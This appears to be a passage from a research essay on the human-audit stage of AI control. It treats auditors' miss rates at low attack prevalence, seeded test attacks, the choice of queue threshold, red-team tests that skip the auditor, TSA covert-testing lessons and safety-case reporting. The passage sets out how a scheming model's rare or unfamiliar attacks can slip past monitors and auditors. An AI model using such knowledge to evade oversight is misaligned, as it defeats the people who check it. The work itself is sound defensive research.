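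Scattered seeds take time to make. If a realistic imitation of an attack takes an hour to build, 103 of them take 13 working days, six times as long as auditors spend reading them. The developer can reuse imitations only until its auditors start to recognise them. Even so, a developer with no money for extra reading could leave about 9% of the queue unread to make room for the seeds. It would then catch 6.1 attacks on average instead of 5.6.

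These estimates use miss rates from people who searched for tools, cells and tumours, and nobody has tested the remedies on auditors of AI. The estimates also assume that seeded attacks resemble real ones.

### Attacks that nobody thought to seed

Becker and colleagues found that detection of a letter did not improve unless that letter was sometimes seeded. This is the main reason to doubt that seeding would work as well on real attacks. A developer can imitate only the attacks it has thought of, and a scheming model may do something else. Seeding would then make auditors expect the wrong things.

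It is unclear how closely seeded attacks must match real ones. In the 2007 experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts differed from those in the ordinary images, and people still found more of the weapons in the ordinary images. A seeded theft of one password might therefore help auditors notice the theft of another. Becker and colleagues think varied guns, knives and bombs might even prompt people to look for weapons in general, but they did not test this. They made their Ts and Os as different as they could, so real attacks may have more in common with one another than those letters did.

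Training studies also suggest that practice with one kind of target has limited benefits. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, people practised finding knives in X-rays of bags over five sessions. They got better at recognising knives but no better at scanning the bags. A University of Illinois summary concludes that screeners need to train on a variety of weapons and may need more training as new ones appear.

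For a fixed number of seeds, adding more kinds of attack reduces the benefit for each kind, because people see each one less often. If 103 seeds are spread over 20 kinds, each queue contains about five of each. Auditors could instead each look for only some kinds of attack. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which dividing the targets among several searchers reduced misses. But several people would then have to read every item, and perhaps none of them would feel responsible for an attack that is on no one's list.

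Suppose the eight flagged attacks are all of different kinds and the developer has seeded examples of five of those kinds. If auditors recognise 84% of attacks of the kinds they have practised on but only 27% of the rest, as players of the phone game did with the rarest items, they will catch five of the eight on average. Their hit rate would be 63% on the real attacks, compared with 84% on the seeded ones.

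## How designs and red-team tests count the human auditor

To calculate how safe a monitored model is, a designer needs a figure for the auditor's hit rate. The designer can assume that auditors catch every attack they review, that they catch a fixed share such as 80%, or that they catch a smaller share as attacks become rarer in the queue. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that published control designs assume an audit reveals the attack. *READY or Not*, the study of AI agents in companies, uses fixed rates. The choice of assumption can determine how long the audit queue should be.

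### When a longer queue catches fewer attacks

Suppose the developer in the running example can choose between two thresholds for the suspicion score. The lower threshold gives the wide queue described earlier, with 1,008 items, including 8 of the 10 attacks (a prevalence of 0.8%). The higher threshold gives a narrow queue of 207 items, including 7 of the attacks (a prevalence of 3.4%). Either way, auditors read every item in the queue.

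| Assumption about auditors | Hit rate, narrow queue | Hit rate, wide queue | End-to-end catch rate, narrow queue | End-to-end catch rate, wide queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Right at a fixed rate | 80% | 80% | 56% | 64% |
| Less often right when attacks are rarer | 85% | 70% | 59.5% | 56% |
| Same, following Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers | 77% | 69% | 54% | 55% |

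A designer who assumes perfect auditors will always prefer the longest queue that the audit budget allows, because every extra attack in it counts as caught. Assuming a fixed detection rate instead lowers the results for both queues in proportion, so the same queue still looks better, but a queue may no longer meet the developer's target. If the developer wants to catch at least 60% of attacks, both queues pass with perfect auditors, but only the longer one passes at a fixed rate of 80%.

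If the hit rate depends on prevalence, auditors can catch more attacks with the narrow queue. The wide queue contains eight attacks for every seven in the narrow one, so auditors catch fewer with it if their hit rate is less than seven eighths of what it is in the narrow queue. If they recognise 85% of attacks in the narrow queue, they have to recognise more than about 74% in the wide one for the extra reading to catch more attacks.

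The rates of 85% and 70% are assumptions. The last row instead takes its rates from a straight line, plotted against the logarithm of prevalence, through the volunteers' miss rates of 16% at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%. With those rates, the two queues catch almost the same number of attacks. The narrow queue would still be better for most developers, because one auditor can read it in a little over four days instead of 21. If the hit rate falls as steeply as it did in the phone game, the narrow queue should do much better.

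The developer could also use some of the saved time to have a second auditor read the narrow queue. If the two auditors overlap about as much as the radiologists in the breast-screening studies, the hit rate would rise from 85% to between 88% and 93%. The auditors would then catch 61% to 65% of all attacks, with less than nine days of reading.

### Varying the reviewers' success rate

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) deals with a similar uncertainty about human reviewers. SNAP is the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to cover part of the benefits' cost. The paper's simulation, based on public records of past errors, compares ways for staff to double-check cases before the state pays benefits.

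In one version, an AI model flags specific discrepancies and staff check only those. In another, staff check the flags first and then search unflagged cases, starting with the ones a statistical model rates most likely to contain errors. The main calculation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. Chohlas-Wood then changes one rate at a time and counts how many of 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) get below 6%.

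| Assumption | AI flags alone | AI flags plus search of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 19 | 26 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |

Poor reviewers do as much damage as a poor AI model when staff check only the flags, and slightly more when staff also search unflagged cases. That search can find an error that the AI missed, but nobody rechecks a case once a reviewer has dealt with its flags. Likewise, in an audit queue, a random sample of unflagged outputs might include an attack that the monitor missed, but an attack that an auditor clears will usually go undetected.

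This is a good example for AI audits to follow because readers can see which conclusions depend on the reviewers. The number of states that avoid the penalty changes with the assumptions about reviewers, but flags plus search usually costs less than relying on the statistical model alone under every set of assumptions that Chohlas-Wood tried. In the running example, the same exercise gives an end-to-end catch rate of 48% if auditors recognise 60% of flagged attacks, 64% if they recognise 80%, and 80% if they recognise them all.

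The simulation assumes fixed success rates, which stay the same however rare errors are. That is reasonable for benefit payments, because the simulation also assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors. In an audit queue where fewer than 1% of items are attacks, the designer should also vary the hit rate with prevalence.

### How red-team tests flatter the human stage

In a red-team test, people play the attacker to find out whether the defences work. If the test ends when the monitor flags an attack, no auditor takes part, and the test measures only the monitor's hit rate. The developer in the running example would then report that it catches 80% of attacks. The true figure is 56%, because the auditors recognise only 70% of the attacks that the monitor flags.

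Such a shortcut can hide failures in the human check. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes an undercover tester who set off a metal detector. The officers who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A test of the detector alone would have recorded a success.

Including people in a test isn't enough if it contains too many attacks. Peltier and Becker had the same students search for targets at two different rates. The students' hit rate minus their false-alarm rate was 56 percentage points when half of the displays contained targets and 40 when a tenth did. Shenoy and colleagues' test, in which half of the cases were sabotaged, may likewise overstate how well people detect rare attacks.

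Realistic prevalence is as impractical in tests with text as in visual search. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* (Nasser, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), 50 students sorted emails from a pool that was half phishing while directing simulated trains. With phishing at 1%, they would have needed over 12 hours instead of 15 minutes to see as many phishing emails. Nasser and colleagues list the unrealistic mix among the study's limitations. They also acknowledge that the students knew what the study was about, which tends to make people more suspicious and analytical than in everyday life.

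The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, has struggled to keep its staff from recognising covert tests. According to *TSA Covert Testing*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests that TSA officials had been running at their own airports. TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high, as GAO had already reported in 2016, and blamed this partly on local officials' failure to keep the tests secret.

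TSA then sent teams from elsewhere to run the same scenarios as the local testers. Over three successive six-month periods, screeners at passenger checkpoints caught a smaller share of the visiting teams' items than of the local testers', and the difference was larger than TSA considered acceptable. For checked baggage, the two groups' results were close enough. The detection rates are classified.

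GAO staff saw how screeners could find out about the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. In 2006, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009), a TSA official emailed staff a warning describing the testers' appearance. Leaks may not explain the whole difference, because local teams bought some of the materials for their test items themselves, and some teams may have made items that were easier to spot.

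### Why rarity can't explain a 95% failure rate

The best-known result of covert testing comes from a separate 2015 series by the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General. Fishel and colleagues reported that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 95%. The results are classified, and the figure came from officials who knew them. Peltier and Becker cite the figure as a miss rate for baggage screeners and suggest that the low-prevalence effect may cause such high rates. Real bombs are rare enough at airports for the effect to matter.

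But the tests measured much more than the screeners' ability to recognise a weapon. John Roth (2015) said in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as Inspector General, that they covered the whole checkpoint and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. Some layers of security were missing. Roth (2016) adds in *Frustrated Travelers* that the tests covered the software that automatically recognises suspicious objects.

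The end-to-end catch rate in these tests was 3 in 70, or 4.3%. Suppose rarity had reduced the screeners' hit rate to 70%, as it did for Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers. A 4.3% catch rate would then mean that equipment and procedures gave the screeners a proper chance to recognise only 6% of the items. If the screeners' hit rate had been 27%, as it was for the phone-game players with the rarest items, that share would still have been only 16%. Most of the failure must therefore have come from something other than rarity.

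The *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) reports that covert tests at 20 airports in 2017 again exposed failures of people, technology and procedures. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* puts that year's failure rate at around 80%, citing an unnamed source. Real attacks were presumably just as rare as in 2015, so rarity doesn't explain the difference between the two years, although the tests themselves may have differed. Neither series included a comparison in which weapons were common, so neither measures how much rarity contributed to the failures.

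An AI developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by recording whether the monitor flagged each test attack, whether an auditor opened the item, and whether the auditor reported it. The reason for a miss is harder to establish. TSA asked its testers to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not taking the procedure seriously enough. GAO found that the testers it observed chose one by default after ruling out the other two.

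### Measuring auditors with seeded attacks

A developer can measure its auditors' hit rate by planting attacks in the real queue and counting how many the auditors report. It should first run the attacks through the monitor and plant only those it flags, because the end-to-end calculation requires the auditors' hit rate on flagged attacks.

Suppose auditors catch 21 of 30 seeded attacks. The measured hit rate is 70%, but luck could easily have moved it several points either way. A 95% confidence interval contains every true hit rate h that is reasonably compatible with the result:

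|0.70 − h| ≤ 1.96 × √(h × (1 − h)/30)

This gives a range of about 52% to 83%. With a monitor that flags 80% of attacks, the end-to-end catch rate could be from 42% to 67%. The developer needs about 80 seeded attacks to narrow the auditors' range to about 10 percentage points either side of 70%, and over 300 to narrow it to 5 points either side. If auditors recognise 85% of attacks in a narrow queue and 70% in a wide one, a test would need about 120 seeded attacks in each queue to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

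Each seed counts as a separate test in these figures, but thirty versions of the same password theft would mostly measure how well auditors recognise that theft.

Seeding also changes the prevalence that the developer is trying to reproduce. Adding 30 seeds to the wide queue raises the share of attacks from 0.8% (8 of 1,008 items) to 3.7% (38 of 1,038). That is slightly higher than the share in the narrow queue, so auditors might recognise 85% of the seeds even if they recognise only 70% of attacks when the wide queue has no seeds.

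The developer can limit the distortion by spreading the seeds across more queues. With two in each queue, prevalence rises only to 1%, but using all 30 seeds takes 15 queues. One auditor would need more than 300 working days to read those queues, and a team of five would need about three months.

This doesn't work if real attacks are much rarer. If one flagged item in 12,500 is an attack, planting one seed per 1,000 items makes attacks more than 13 times as common. To no more than double the prevalence, the developer could plant only one seed per 12,500 items, which is about a year of work for one auditor. A test with 30 seeds would then take about 30 auditor-years.

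A more practical test would measure the hit rate at several higher prevalences and extrapolate, but the result would depend on the assumed shape of the decline. If auditors recognise 85% of attacks at a prevalence of 3.4% and 70% at 0.8%, a straight line against the logarithm of prevalence predicts a hit rate of 22% at one in 12,500. If the decline levels off below 0.8%, the hit rate stays near 70%. No practical number of seeded attacks would show which prediction is right.

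The developer could instead keep seeding permanently, which would make seeds part of the auditors' normal conditions. The measured hit rate would then apply to real work as long as real attacks resembled the seeds. If the developer stopped seeding after a successful test, that rate would no longer apply.

Auditors must also be unable to tell seeds from other items before they judge them. TSA's inspection office, which runs covert tests separately from local officials, has rules that would suit AI audits. According to GAO, it tests several checkpoints at the same time and leaves after the first round, because screeners who discover a test soon tell others. It discards results from officers who have seen the same test item before, under rules it sets before testing begins, and it reports a confidence interval for every detection rate. An AI developer could have people outside the audit team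 make the seeds, send each one to several auditors at once, and then retire it.

The developer must also count false alarms, since an auditor who reported every item would catch every seed. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can measure sensitivity (d′) with a standard error of about 0.25. When false alarms are uncommon, most of that uncertainty comes from having too few clean cases. An audit queue has plenty of harmless items, so the number of seeds usually limits the precision.

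### What a safety case should report

A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes one for a system in which AI helps people evaluate contract bids. The rate of inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8%, below a limit of 5% set in advance, with 95% confidence. Setting the limit in advance is worth copying because it stops a developer from choosing one that its results already meet. But consistency would be the wrong measure for audits, because auditors who all approve every attack would still be perfectly consistent.

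The minimum share of flagged attacks that auditors must recognise should follow from what the safety case claims. Suppose a developer claims an 80% chance of catching a scheming model at least once in two attempts. The end-to-end catch rate then has to be at least 55%, so if the monitor flags 80% of attacks, auditors have to recognise at least 69% of those flagged. If auditors recognise 21 out of 30 in a test, their rate is slightly above 69%, but the confidence interval goes down to 52%, so the result doesn't support the claim. Recognising 27 out of 30 would support it, because the interval starts at 74%.

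The safety case should state this minimum of 69% next to the measured rate, so readers can see how much worse the auditors could be before the argument fails. It should also give the false-alarm rate, the kinds of attack the developer seeded, and the prevalence of attacks during the test and in normal use. A result of 27 out of 30 is much less reassuring if seeds made up half the queue.

A measured hit rate can also go out of date. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4%. Lost skill is one possible reason, though changes in patients or in the doctors' effort could also have contributed. If auditors' hit rate falls in the same way, the end-to-end catch rate can fall even while the monitor and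 the audit budget still match the safety case.

If a safety case relies on human auditors, Gan and Gan therefore want it to explain how the developer will keep them skilled enough, including during the time it takes to train more. They measure skill by the square of d′, after subtracting what an untrained person would achieve. Suppose auditors lose a tenth of that skill every quarter and new training takes four quarters to have any effect. With false alarms on 5% of harmless items, they would have to recognise about 96% of attacks at the start to still recognise 90% in the last quarter before the training takes effect.

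To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and every licensed operator must pass a test each year. Gan and Gan propose similar rules for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of checking without AI help, regular tests, and supervised practice for anyone who falls short. They would set the minimum by the hit rate the organisation needs rather than by a number of hours.
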